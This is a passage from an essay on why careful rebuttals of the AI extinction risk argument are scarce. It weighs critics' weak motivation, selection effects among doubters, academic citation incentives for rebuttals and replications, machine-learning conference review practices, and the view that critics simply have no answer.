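Some critics think the movement does harm. They may see fear of extinction as an excuse for ignoring discrimination, or, like the "effective accelerationists", who want powerful AI as soon as possible, they may fear that the movement will delay enormous benefits. Such people write angrily, sometimes with good reason. Political partisans are also highly motivated to write, but they use arguments to beat the other side and keep quiet about any that would help it. Climate change was not a partisan issue at first, but once people associated it with the left, right-wing newspapers and television channels began to support denial.

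Writers who are paid to write rebuttals tend to be calmer, but they have an incentive to agree with whoever is paying. Fossil fuel companies had billions of dollars at stake and funded climate sceptics. In 2024 titotal thought AI companies had no such reason to pay for rebuttals, because fear of AI had not yet hurt their profits, but expected this to change if the fear led to strict regulation. Critics could also win prizes, but a prize is much less dependable than a salary.

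Personal dislike also motivates critics, and it usually shows in their tone. Critics who write for amusement do lazy work, because they can get a laugh without being fair. When an effective altruist organisation acquired a manor house, mockers called it a castle because that was funnier. People who care about truth would write the best criticism, but the internet is full of false statements, and they have no special reason to rebut the AI risk argument in particular.

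Titotal wrote these articles mainly for amusement, and partly out of some dislike of prominent effective altruists. The work meant learning the movement's jargon, following its debates for hours and then spending dozens of hours on a piece that readers would probably mildly approve of and forget. The forum's members were kind, and titotal is proud of the result. But the articles earned no money, and the work was at times unpleasant and bad for titotal's mental health. Titotal concludes that taking it on was not a rational decision. This is one writer's account, and people who considered writing such articles but decided against it have left no similar record.

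A strongly motivated critic may also have good reason not to be careful. A commenter called Jason argued below the essay that someone whose main aim is to prevent regulation needs to influence voters. Perhaps 90% of voters, he wrote, will respond more to a good joke than to a rigorous article, so making AI safety look ridiculous is a sensible use of that critic's time.

### How departures distort the balance of argument

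Most doubters lose interest before they know the argument well, which changes how the debate looks to those who stay. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposts the economist Philip Trammell's explanation of this effect. In his account, people come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of the world's talent, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments, which random error makes seem more or less convincing than it really is. Those who are unimpressed leave. The others raise objections, hear a second round of arguments, and decide again whether to continue. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments are believers, but if we picked people at random and made them hear everything, most might remain unconvinced.

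Suppose 1,000 people consider the five premises of the AI risk argument in order, each premise convinces 80% of those who consider it, and anyone who rejects a premise leaves.

| Premise | People who consider it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |

Of the 1,000 people, 328 accept the whole argument and 672 do not. But 80% of the 410 who considered all five premises are believers, so a believer can truthfully say that most people who have gone through the whole argument accept it. Individual doubters also look isolated. Someone who rejects premise 2 disagrees with four fifths of the people who considered it, including everyone who rejected a later premise. Trammell found this second result more disturbing, because believers can feel sure that each sceptic has made an obvious mistake.

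Doubters also have less motivation to write. If one believer in ten writes something about the argument, and one doubter in a hundred does, there will be about 33 texts in favour and 7 against. A reader like Emily then finds nearly five times as much material on the believers' side, even though doubters outnumber believers two to one. The seven critics also disagree about where the fault lies. Two attack premise 1, and each of the other premises gets one or two critics at most. All these numbers are invented, and they would be the same if the argument were sound and the 672 doubters had each made a mistake.

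An implausible first step in an argument reduces criticism of all the later ones. Noosphere89 quotes another writer, 1a3orn, who compares this to the emails in which a supposed prince offers a share of his fortune. The absurd story puts off sensible people early, so the swindler deals only with the gullible. An argument can lose critics in the same way without anyone intending it. If only 40% of people accepted premise 1 in the example, 400 people instead of 800 would go on to premise 2, and every later premise would have half as many critics. Many people have dismissed premise 1, the prediction of machines far more capable than people, as science fiction, so the argument may have lost some of its best potential critics.

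The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives this kind of selection as one reason to distrust very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He and other members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, have compared the debate to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so a fair-minded Christian may feel that his side has the better arguments. Likewise, an engineer who thinks at first hearing that the chance of disaster is below one in a million will not spend years as a dissident in a field she considers silly. Any objections she gave on the spot would probably be weak, and believers would have replies to them, but her case might be much stronger if she had to work on it for years.

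If that is true, a clever person's weak objection does not show that she could do no better. But it may not be true, and her objections might still be weak after years of work. The forecasters also had a counterexample to generally distrusting the better-organised side. Defenders of evolution, who were right, compiled a large online archive of replies to creationist claims.

As effective altruism devotes more attention to AI, titotal argues, members who care mostly about global health can leave for a health charity, where all of the money goes to health instead of half. Those who stay then agree with one another more. Many also depend on the movement for jobs, friends or partners, so it is hard for them to conclude that their heroes are foolish and their friends should be out of work.

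### Experts who have not met the argument

Many experts have not even considered premise 1. Someone who has never encountered the argument is not waiting for a colleague to refute it, and we cannot say that she has no answer to it, because she hasn't looked for one.

Field's survey gives an idea of how many experts are in this position. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Besides academics, the respondents included 18 people from industry and 10 AI safety researchers. They rated their knowledge of eight technical terms on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The share who had at most heard of the term was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their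 supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue what people want).

These figures probably overstate the ignorance, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook term for choosing a model that makes the fewest or smallest errors on its training data. Most of them presumably do this in their work. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some of those who did not know the term "instrumental convergence" must have accepted something close to the idea.

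However, people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer the survey, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, so the rest of the profession may know less than his respondents. The survey was also conducted before 2025, and more researchers may have encountered the argument since then.

People who knew the terms were less dismissive of the risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that doubt may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the link is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the opinion that people overstate catastrophic risks is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Trammell's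 process would also produce such a link even if nobody learned anything persuasive, because people who find the first arguments unconvincing stop reading and never learn the terms.

As part of the survey, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, two of them specifically about AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the texts had any effect. The reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it does not support the idea that hearing the argument would be enough to change doubters' minds.

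Some experts have a reason not to read about AI risk. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, and someone who thinks so is unlikely to spend months reading about it. Experts may also be more worried about other things. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main answer. The researchers could still take extinction seriously, so this doesn't mean that they reject the AI risk argument, but people usually write about what worries them most.

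### Are doubters really unmotivated?

Several readers of *Motivation gaps* disagreed with it. One commenter, Larks, thought titotal had overlooked a very common motive, which is that people love to criticise, especially when somebody seems to claim moral superiority over them. This is surely true, and it helps explain why there is so much loose criticism. But people get that pleasure quickly, in an evening at most, so it is unlikely to keep anyone reading for months.

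Larks also doubted that more motivation would turn a careless critic into a careful one. The essay ranks criticism by the effort it takes, from offhand remarks, angry tweets, quick blog posts and sensational newspaper articles up to fair and rigorous papers, and suggests that paying people to work on criticism moves them up this scale. Larks replied that the careful writers on both sides are careful by temperament and would not write nasty newspaper articles if nobody paid them. Jason answered that motivation is necessary but not sufficient. On Jason's account, fair-minded people with little motivation write nothing, so the angry tweets come from people who are both unmotivated and rude.

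Another commenter, David T, gave the example of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In his opinion, she writes rigorous papers on the subjects she studies, such as bias in language models, and shallow dismissals of groups in technology that she dislikes. If that is fair, she can write carefully but saves the effort for subjects she thinks are important. He added that nobody on the other side writes good rebuttals of her papers either, though he allowed that they may not disagree with the papers. People who worry about extinction seem as reluctant as anyone else to spend months refuting work on a subject they don't consider urgent.

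Larks also objected that the first people to argue for AI risk had no funding, and lost money and standing by doing so. This weakens the contrast in funding, since good arguments for AI risk came before the half-billion dollars. It is less of a problem for the rest of the explanation. The early advocates thought humanity's survival was at stake, which is reason enough to put up with poverty and ridicule. Unpaid doubters don't have that reason to write rebuttals.

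The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether critics lack motivation, because some people stand to lose immense sums if fear of AI becomes politically powerful. David T replied that the heads of AI companies were then asking for regulation, which he took as a sign that they hoped to shape it to their advantage. Greenblatt thought there were other explanations, such as outside pressure or real concern. He also suggested that financial interest might not lead to careful rebuttals, because a serious reply draws attention to an argument that a company may prefer to ignore. The industry's money is therefore stronger evidence that doubters have a motive to resist the argument than that they have a motive to examine its premises in public.

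As titotal concedes, being more motivated doesn't make one side right. The people who thought that CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer cared far more about the issue than those who thought it was minor, and they were correct. A motivation gap can therefore explain a shortage of good replies without giving any reason to doubt the argument. titotal recommends imagining how strong the weaker side's case would be if it too had a hundred full-time advocates. That is hard to do without imagining whatever one already believes, and it could excuse the critics of any argument, however good.

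Raemon, a LessWrong member, raised a different problem in reply to Noosphere89. He spent about four years reading replies to the AI risk argument, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and became more worried because the critics did not seem to understand its main points. Lack of interest is a poor explanation for this, since these critics had chosen to reply. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for the argument, but thought selection was so strong that the state of the debate could only ever be limited evidence. Raemon is also judging the critics as someone the argument has persuaded. He has since found some who address most of the real points, but none who convinced him that the danger is small.

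Dave could have found better critics than the ones on his forum. Philosophers have argued carefully for and against God's existence for many centuries, although atheists lack the motive of saving souls, and universities now pay people to examine such arguments whatever they think of the conclusion. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has done the same for effective altruism's ideas, commented on *Motivation gaps* that the gap affects learning as well as writing. He argued that it rarely makes sense to spend years studying an idea you find unpromising, so very good academics publish poorly informed criticism. Another reader objected that a thoughtful opinion piece cannot require years of study. Thorstad replied that he had needed at least a year to write anything good about effective altruism, in a job that had no teaching duties and let him spend half of his research time on the subject.

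## The view that academic careers do not reward rebuttals

Thorstad's job left him time to spend a year learning about effective altruism. Most academics would damage their prospects by doing the same. Appointments, promotions and grants depend on academic credit, meaning the publications, citations and standing a scholar gains from her work. A scholar may know how to refute the AI risk argument and want it refuted, but still work on something else because a rebuttal would bring her less credit than an ordinary paper.

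How much this deters her depends on how much less credit the rebuttal would bring. Suppose a rebuttal and an ordinary paper would each take 300 hours, and the ordinary paper would bring her credit that she values at 400 hours of her time. If the rebuttal would bring 80% as much credit, she gives up the equivalent of 80 hours by choosing it, and a moderate wish to correct people's mistakes might make up for that. If no journal would accept the rebuttal, she gives up all 400. We therefore need to know how much credit a published rebuttal earns and how hard it is to publish one.

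### What a comment does for a career

Scholars earn credit mainly by being the first to establish something. Later researchers cite a new result, method or theory because they use it in their own work. A refutation often gives them nothing to use. It may persuade them to stop relying on a paper, but then they have no reason to cite either the paper or its critic.

The *American Economic Review*, one of the most prestigious journals in economics, has long published comments, which are papers that challenge an earlier article in the same journal. Comments made up more than 10% of its papers in the 1980s and into the 1990s, but the share has since fallen to 2 or 3%. For *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) asked everyone who had edited the journal since 1985 about the decline. All replied, and they agreed that the journal had never explicitly changed its policy.

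Orley Ashenfelter, one of these editors, believed that comments earn fewer "points" than other publications in tenure decisions, and that universities began counting points this way in the 1980s. Another, Robert Moffitt, suspected that economists don't expect a comment to look strong on a CV, and that they dread months of argument with the original authors. He thought many would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one along the way. Other editors suggested causes that have little to do with careers. Ben Bernanke wondered whether critics were expanding their comments into full papers, and Pinelopi Goldberg wondered whether articles had become so thorough that they left fewer questions open. These are all guesses, but the editors had seen a great many submissions.

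The journal also has to accept the comment. Esther Duflo told the researchers that it publishes one only if it would significantly interest general readers, for example because the comment overturns a result in a very influential paper. The criticised author is one of the referees and usually outranks the critic. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found 56 comments from 2010 to 2020. On average, the criticised authors had held a doctorate for 15 years and published six papers in the five leading economics journals, while the critics had held theirs for nine years and published 1.4 such papers.

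A young critic may therefore make an enemy of someone who will later referee her papers or advise on her promotion. Ankel-Peters and colleagues did not look for retaliation, so we do not know how often it happens. The risk does not seem to deter everyone, since 63% of the critics in their data received fewer than 100 citations in the year before their comment appeared. For these critics, a comment in such a famous journal may have been the best publication they could get.

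In 2006 the marine ecologist Boris Worm and his colleagues projected in *Science* that every fishery then in use would collapse by 2048. Other researchers published ten rebuttals, three of them by the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn. *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* (Branch, 2013) recounts that Worm and Hilborn met for a radio interview, decided that a public fight was helping nobody, and invited about 20 other scientists to compile better data with them. Their joint paper, also in *Science*, reported that fishing had fallen to sustainable rates in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems. Hilborn's criticism thus led to a paper worth listing on a CV, although producing it took a second project.

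### How often people cite rebuttals

Hilborn also published the best-known study of what happens to rebuttals, with Jeannette Banobi and Trevor Branch, in 2011. They compared citations of seven prominent fisheries papers with citations of the 24 rebuttals to them. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) gives 2,982 citations for the seven papers and 323 for the rebuttals, or 426 per original and about 13 per rebuttal. The gap was smaller per year, with the originals cited 17 times as often, presumably because they had been in print for longer.

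Only 5% of the citations to the original papers were critical, according to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Some people who cited a rebuttal wrote as if it supported the paper it attacked. The rebuttals in *Science* and *Nature* averaged 1.7 pages, compared with 7.2 pages elsewhere, and the longer ones in less famous journals did better. A careful rebuttal of the AI risk argument would not fit into 1.7 pages, since stating the argument's five premises fairly would take up most of the space.

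Seven papers from one field are a small sample, but comments in the *American Economic Review* did little better. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found that a comment received about 7 citations a year, while its target received 74. Averaged over the individual disputes, comments had 14% as many citations as their targets, and no comment reached 40%. The average rose only to 22% when the critics were more eminent, by at least one measure, than the authors they criticised. After the comments appeared, 68 of the original authors cited their own criticised articles in a total of 190 papers and mentioned the comment in 22 of them.

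Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) used a much larger sample in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*. They collected more than 3,000 critical letters, short pieces that a journal publishes to criticise a particular paper, from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the journals of the American Physical Society. Only about 10% of the later papers that cited a criticised article in the three general journals also cited the letter, compared with about 15% for the physics journals. These shares fell over time. Most of those who cited the letter worked on closely related subjects, so readers from other fields apparently never learned of the criticism.

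Chen and colleagues read a sample of the letters and found that most rested on substantial work, such as new data or a partial repetition of the original study.

These studies also measured whether criticism harms its target, which matters to a critic who wants to change minds. Chen and colleagues compared each criticised paper with a similar one from the same journal that had received no letter. The criticised papers gained citations just as fast, and their authors published as much as before and were cited as often. In economics, Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, found no sign that 204 studies lost citations after other researchers repeated them and reported the results. Felix Schafmeister reached the same conclusion in work described in the Stockholm School of Economics' *How do replications affect the citation rate of existing literature?*. In May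 2026, researchers at SIPS (2026), a conference on improving psychological science, presented preliminary work that draws on more than 1,000 replications from many fields. They too say that a failed replication often does not seem to reduce use of the original claim.

If experts know or suspect this pattern, it could discourage even those who don't care about their careers. A blogger at the marine science blog Southern Fried Science discusses a paper they consider deeply flawed, and asks why most of the scientists qualified to answer it had not done so. Some are too busy with paid projects. Others, the blogger suggests, think that hardly anybody reads scientific papers, or fear that a rebuttal would raise the flawed paper's citation count and make it look more widely accepted. The fear about citations seems mistaken, because Chen and colleagues found that rebuttals had almost no effect on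 them in either direction.

But researchers can cite a paper without believing the claim that its critics attacked. Branch later read 664 papers that cited Worm's article, and only 11% mentioned the projected collapse in 2048. Most cited it for something else, such as its findings on biodiversity. Worm and his co-authors cited the article in 55 later papers and repeated the projection in just one. Researchers close to the dispute seem to have dropped the refuted claim while continuing to cite the paper. A careful rebuttal of one premise of the AI risk argument might likewise lead fewer people to rely on that premise, even if *Superintelligence* were cited as widely as ever.

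### Comparing a critic with herself

Rebuttals get fewer citations than the papers they criticize mostly because critics choose famous targets. Chen and colleagues found that letters went disproportionately to the most-cited papers in each journal. The gap is therefore weak evidence that criticism goes unrewarded. A young economist who comments on a celebrated article would otherwise have written an ordinary paper, and most ordinary papers get few citations too.

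In *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?*, Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024) describe the proper comparison as an experiment in which many scholars each write one replication, a study that checks an earlier result, and then spend the same amount of time on an ordinary paper. Nobody can run that experiment, so they collected 428 replications that economists had published between 1958 and 2021 and looked for papers similar to those the economists would have written instead.

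The usual comparison gave the usual answer. Replications received an average of 3.2 citations a year and their targets 35.1, and 97% of the replications had fewer citations than their target. The other comparisons came out very differently:

| What the replication is compared with | Median replication | Average of the ratios | Share of replications with fewer citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same year that cite the same target | 5% to 48% fewer citations | 12% to 119% more | 51% to 72% |
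| The same author's other papers from that year | no difference to 22% fewer | 132% to 227% more | 50% to 55% |
| Other papers in the same journal issue | 25% to 51% fewer | 1% to 66% more | 58% to 74% |

Each cell gives a range because a replication often has several comparison papers, and the result depends on whether we use the mean or the median of their citations. The largest penalty, 51%, comes from the comparison with papers in the same issue, which shows the citations an editor gives up by printing a replication. For authors, the results range from a 48% penalty to a 227% gain.

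The big gains are averages, and a few extreme cases can produce them. Suppose ten scholars each write a replication and an ordinary paper. Four of the replications get half as many citations as the ordinary paper, five get the same number, and one gets twenty times as many because its author's other paper was hardly cited. The average ratio is 2.7, a gain of 170%, although nine of the ten scholars gained nothing. The real data include at least one such case, in which a replication had about 100 times as many citations as its author's other work from that year.

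The medians are therefore a better guide to what a typical scholar should expect. The comparison with the author's own papers seems the most relevant, because it holds the scholar's ability and reputation roughly constant. In that comparison, the typical penalty is between zero and 22%, and around half of the replications did at least as well as the alternative. For the researcher with 300 hours to spend, that is a loss of at most 88 hours' worth of credit.

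Replications are also shorter than most papers. When Coupé and colleagues compared citations per page within journal issues, the median replication had anywhere from 23% fewer to 11% more, depending on the comparison. Replications that at least partly contradicted the original study tended to do slightly better than those that confirmed it, though most of these differences could be due to chance.

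These results make the credit explanation much weaker than the raw gap suggests, but they leave out every replication that a journal rejected or that an economist decided not to start. Only about one economics paper in a thousand is a replication, which is odd if replications bring nearly as many citations as other work. Journals may be reluctant to take them, or economists may believe the penalty is larger than it is. Coupé and colleagues document how widespread that belief is, and it will put off scholars who hold it whether or not it is true.

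### How far a replication resembles a rebuttal

A rebuttal of the AI risk argument is probably harder to publish than a replication in economics, so the penalty for an author who attempts one is probably larger. An economist replicating a study has a stated result and method to test, and often the original data. If the result does not hold up, referees can check the calculation. A critic of the AI risk argument first has to decide which version to answer, as Barnett and colleagues complained. No calculation will settle whether premise 4 is false, so referees may disagree with the critic's reasoning or with each other.

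On the other hand, a rebuttal of an argument leaves more room for new ideas, which earn credit. *Institutions and the resource curse* (Mehlum et al., 2006), one of the most successful papers in Coupé and colleagues' collection, revisited a study by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner of why African economies had grown slowly. Since 2006, it has received 1,509 citations and the study it replicated has received 502. Mehlum and colleagues offered their own theory, that a country's institutions determine whether its natural resources do harm. A critic of premise 3 could similarly present a new account of when AI systems seek power, and be cited for it by people who have no interest in the dispute.

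Moffitt suspected that many economists prefer to turn their criticism into a new paper. A scholar who did this with an AI risk argument might leave the argument itself out. She could publish a theorem about when trained systems allow shutdown and never mention Bostrom. Her career would benefit, but a worried reader would still have no rebuttal.

The polywater affair is closer to the AI case in one respect, because it concerned a startling claim that many scientists thought absurd. Around 1970, researchers became excited about a supposed new form of water, which turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Diamond (2009), in *The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project*, compared scientists who had written about polywater with scientists who had not. Those who had written about it later received fewer citations, whether they had been for it or against it. He estimated that the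 lost citations were worth roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. Writing about polywater did not make scientists more likely to leave university employment.

On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson concluded that academics do best to ignore any contrarian claim that they don't expect to become mainstream. If they refute it successfully, they are treated no better than the people who believed it. Diamond suggested that a correct refutation can be forgotten because nobody needs to cite it once the subject is closed. He later gave the example of the economist George Stigler, whom few people remember for refuting an important book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means.

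Diamond could not show that writing against polywater caused the loss. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that scientists with time to attack an obvious dead end might already have had less promising research of their own. If so, they would have received fewer citations anyway. The sum lost is also small for a whole career. The affair gives some support to the idea that refuting a strange claim brings no reward, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that doing so ruins careers.

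### Machine learning and its conferences

Economists who want to criticise a paper can at least send a comment to a journal. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, which have no section for comments. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that each conference should create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and links from the criticised papers to the critiques.

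They write that a researcher who finds a serious error currently has only poor options. One researcher discovered that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned rival. He reported this only on Twitter, because he thought the field would not value a publication about it. Others have published in smaller venues, where few people notice. A critique in the online journal *Distill* of a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI system) has 2% as many citations as the paper. This again compares a critique with a famous target, so it shows that the critique was hard to see, but not that its author would have done better by writing something else.

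Reviewers at the main conferences are usually indifferent to critical papers, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, because they never cared about the criticised work and don't see why its failure matters. Less often, they have ties to its authors and are hostile. Reviewers also tend to want a remedy along with the criticism. An editor at ICML, one of the largest conferences, complained that a paper about the failures of certain image-generating models proposed no way to overcome them, although he conceded that acceptance did not strictly require one. One reviewer kept a negative recommendation for the same reason. Critics of the AI risk argument would find this demand especially awkward, because they would be arguing that there is less of a problem to solve.

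Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of their examples come from disputes they took part in. They also mention successes, such as a 2021 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues that appeared at a leading conference and won an award. The team re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, and concluded that many of the claimed improvements were not real.

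Their account of "model collapse" is even closer to the AI risk argument. Several well-known papers had predicted that AI models would quickly deteriorate as they trained on earlier models' text and images. Critics, including some who wrote the proposal, found that the predictions relied on the weak premise that each new model would learn only from the output of the previous one. When the critics mixed real data with the artificial data, as developers would in practice, the models hardly deteriorated. Several researchers therefore did take the trouble to refute an alarming argument about AI by examining its assumptions, but they could do so with experiments, and the argument had appeared in research papers that their colleagues had read.

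Some claims are too vague to rebut in a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a method for training AI on private data. Its inventors called it private without defining privacy, and Carlini objected that this made it impossible to write a paper claiming to break it. Critics of the AI risk argument face a similar problem when its defenders do not say what would count against a premise, and a conference reviewer cannot tell whether the critic has succeeded.

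Schaeffer and colleagues answer some obvious objections to their proposal. A special track might be unnecessary, since the conferences already accept important refutations, but they reply that this happens too rarely and with too much difficulty. The track might also attract petty or vindictive submissions, so they would reject papers that quibble over details or attack people, and would give the criticised authors a part in the review. Refutations can also be wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite one whose authors had to revise it after finding mistakes in their own experiments. They propose stricter reviewing, which would make refutations more trustworthy but also more work for their authors.

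By December 2026, no major machine-learning conference appeared to have created the track. NeurIPS, which had published the proposal among its 2025 position papers, came closest. It adopted as an official track of its 2026 meeting in Sydney the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a programme for checking published results begun in 2018. In the announcement, *MLRC 2026*, the organisers acknowledge that such studies do not fit the field's usual measure of merit, novelty, and say they want to make the effort worthwhile.

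The terms are more modest than Schaeffer and colleagues had hoped. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. Papers must first be accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and do not appear in the conference proceedings. They must also concern work published since 2025 at a leading machine-learning conference or journal, which rules out rebuttals of books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The track that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted would also have been for criticism of conference papers.

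A machine-learning researcher who wants credit for answering the AI risk argument would do better to submit a position paper, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. NeurIPS accepts position papers for arguing a point of view, so they don't need to present a new method. The researcher still has to persuade reviewers that the AI risk argument deserves an answer.

### An argument that grew up outside journals

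Much of the AI risk argument first appeared in blog posts, forum discussions and books for general readers, so rebutting it is a poor way for a scholar to earn credit. A journal like the *American Economic Review* prints comments only on its own articles, so she can't submit her rebuttal as a comment. She has to write a freestanding paper and state the argument herself, and a referee may then ask whether any serious scholar believes it.

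If she does publish, the people most interested in her paper may discuss it at length on LessWrong. This gains her readers, but a forum post does not count in Scopus, the database of academic publications from which Coupé and colleagues took their figures, or in similar databases that universities use to judge researchers. The defenders may also answer her in another post, and she will seem beaten unless she spends more unrewarded time replying.

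The subject was also slightly disreputable for years. Academics who thought talk of machines destroying humanity was science fiction could look down on anyone who wrote about it, even a critic. Hanson's reading of the polywater affair suggests that ignoring the argument was then the sensible choice. Bergstrom and colleagues found that public recognition makes people more eager to volunteer, at least when the burden is small, but being recognized for writing about this subject might have been worse than getting no recognition.

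The place of publication cannot fully explain the shortage of rebuttals. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, and philosophers routinely earn credit by attacking one another's books. A philosopher who could show where Bostrom went wrong would have had a famous book to criticize and a choice of journals. If credit were the main obstacle, we would expect philosophers to have produced many more careful rebuttals than machine-learning researchers, and to have started soon after 2014. Yet when Swoboda and colleagues looked for rigorous academic versions of the popular counterarguments a decade later, they found hardly any. Perhaps philosophers also regarded the subject as beneath them, or knew too little about AI to feel safe writing about it.

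Philosophy journals have become more open to work on the argument since 2024. *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, has published papers that dispute parts of it, including Thorstad's against the intelligence explosion. Swoboda and colleagues' examination of the counterarguments has also appeared in a journal. A philosopher can now answer other journal articles, be cited by their authors, and list the result as ordinary research. If weak credit explains the scarcity of careful rebuttals, they should become more common under these conditions, and the new papers fit that prediction. However, the argument became more prominent in politics and the press at about the same time, so critics also had more reason to care about it. We cannot yet separate the two effects.

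Academic credit matters most to researchers who are not yet established. Ng and LeCun, whose dismissals disappointed Krueger in 2019, were already among the most famous researchers in their field, so spending a few months on work without academic reward would not have harmed their careers. Researchers in industry, who answer to an employer instead of a tenure committee, have less to gain from citations. But a doctoral student or a lecturer on a temporary contract who spends half a year on a rebuttal that no journal accepts may have one paper fewer than her rivals when she next applies for a job.

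## The view that critics are silent because they have no answer

Ng and LeCun did not need academic credit, and AI companies do not depend on it, yet careful rebuttals are lacking from both. People who accept the AI risk argument have a simple explanation, which is that critics may have looked for the step that fails and not found one. They argue that many able people have heard the argument, and some have strong reasons to want it refuted, but their public objections are shallow.

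If critics are silent because they have no answer, the scarcity of careful rebuttals is evidence for the AI risk argument. Free-riding, weak motivation and weak credit would keep experts quiet whether the argument was good or bad, so if they explain the scarcity, it doesn't support the argument.

### Critics who change their minds

The comments under Krueger's *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* include a short version of this view. One commenter calls the case for AI risk "highly disjunctive", meaning that several separate lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion, so anyone who studies them in detail will probably find at least one convincing. The comments give the example of Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used to be a critic and then changed his mind. If this happens often, knowledgeable critics will be rare because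 studying the arguments persuades them.

Suppose there are five independent arguments for AI risk, and each convinces a fifth of the people who study it. A reader has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of rejecting all five, so two thirds of those who study all five end up worried. With ten arguments, 89% do, so few readers remain critics even though most reject any given argument.

The calculation is the same if every line is unsound. A careful reader with a one-in-five chance of missing the flaw in each will accept at least one of the five bad arguments 67% of the time. The lines are also not really independent. They differ over how a system acquires bad goals or how quickly it becomes powerful, but nearly all of them depend on premise 1, that people will build goal-directed systems far more capable than themselves. A critic who could refute that premise would not have to rebut them one by one.

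People who worry about AI disagree about whether disaster could arrive in many separate ways. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, which gives a low figure even when each step is likely. Five steps at 80% each come to 33%. Nate Soares argued that this method is biased because there are many routes to disaster. Sempere, the forecaster who distrusts very high estimates, wrote that he felt social pressure simply to accept Soares's argument. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the argument was good but that nobody should say it had "debunked" Carlsmith's approach. He wrote that people should look at the problem itself before deciding how many routes lead to disaster.

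The commenters under Krueger's post also set a high standard for critics. One nominated Sarah Constantin, whose essay on performance trends in AI had made them think they should perhaps worry less or expect slower progress. Someone replied that AI arriving later would not change the picture much. Another reader, who had a doctorate in semiconductors and worked on machine learning at Netflix, offered to help make the sceptical case and received a list of the qualities a serious critic should have.

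A serious critic, according to this list, is fluent in the arguments of *Superintelligence* and expects to go on answering replies for years. Those requirements are reasonable, but the critic must also be serious about solving the problem, as people would be if they knew that aliens were coming in thirty years. Someone who has concluded that there is no problem to solve cannot meet this last requirement, so readers who insist on it will find few good critics even if the argument for AI risk is bad. One commenter who sometimes wrote sceptical pieces complained that it was hard to get anyone to criticise them, and another participant admitted to not having read much of that commenter's work.

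### What Bengio and Bensinger heard

Yoshua Bengio has debated AI safety many times, often with his friend LeCun. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he answers thirteen kinds of objection. He writes that many of them are only intuitions from people who are sure that AI is safe but give no persuasive argument for it. Some say, for example, that AI systems just predict the next word or lack true intelligence. Bengio replies that the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals, not on whether it thinks as people do.

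Only about six of the thirteen objections dispute any of the five premises. Three are claims that AI will not reach or exceed human ability, or not for a long time. Others are that advanced AI will be kind, that companies will build only well-behaved systems, or that good AIs will defeat bad ones. Five concern policy, such as the fear that China will overtake the United States, and the remaining two concern how to reason about risks that nobody can measure. This somewhat supports the view that critics have no answer, since people often change the subject when they lack one. But people who care only about a policy have no need to discuss the premises.

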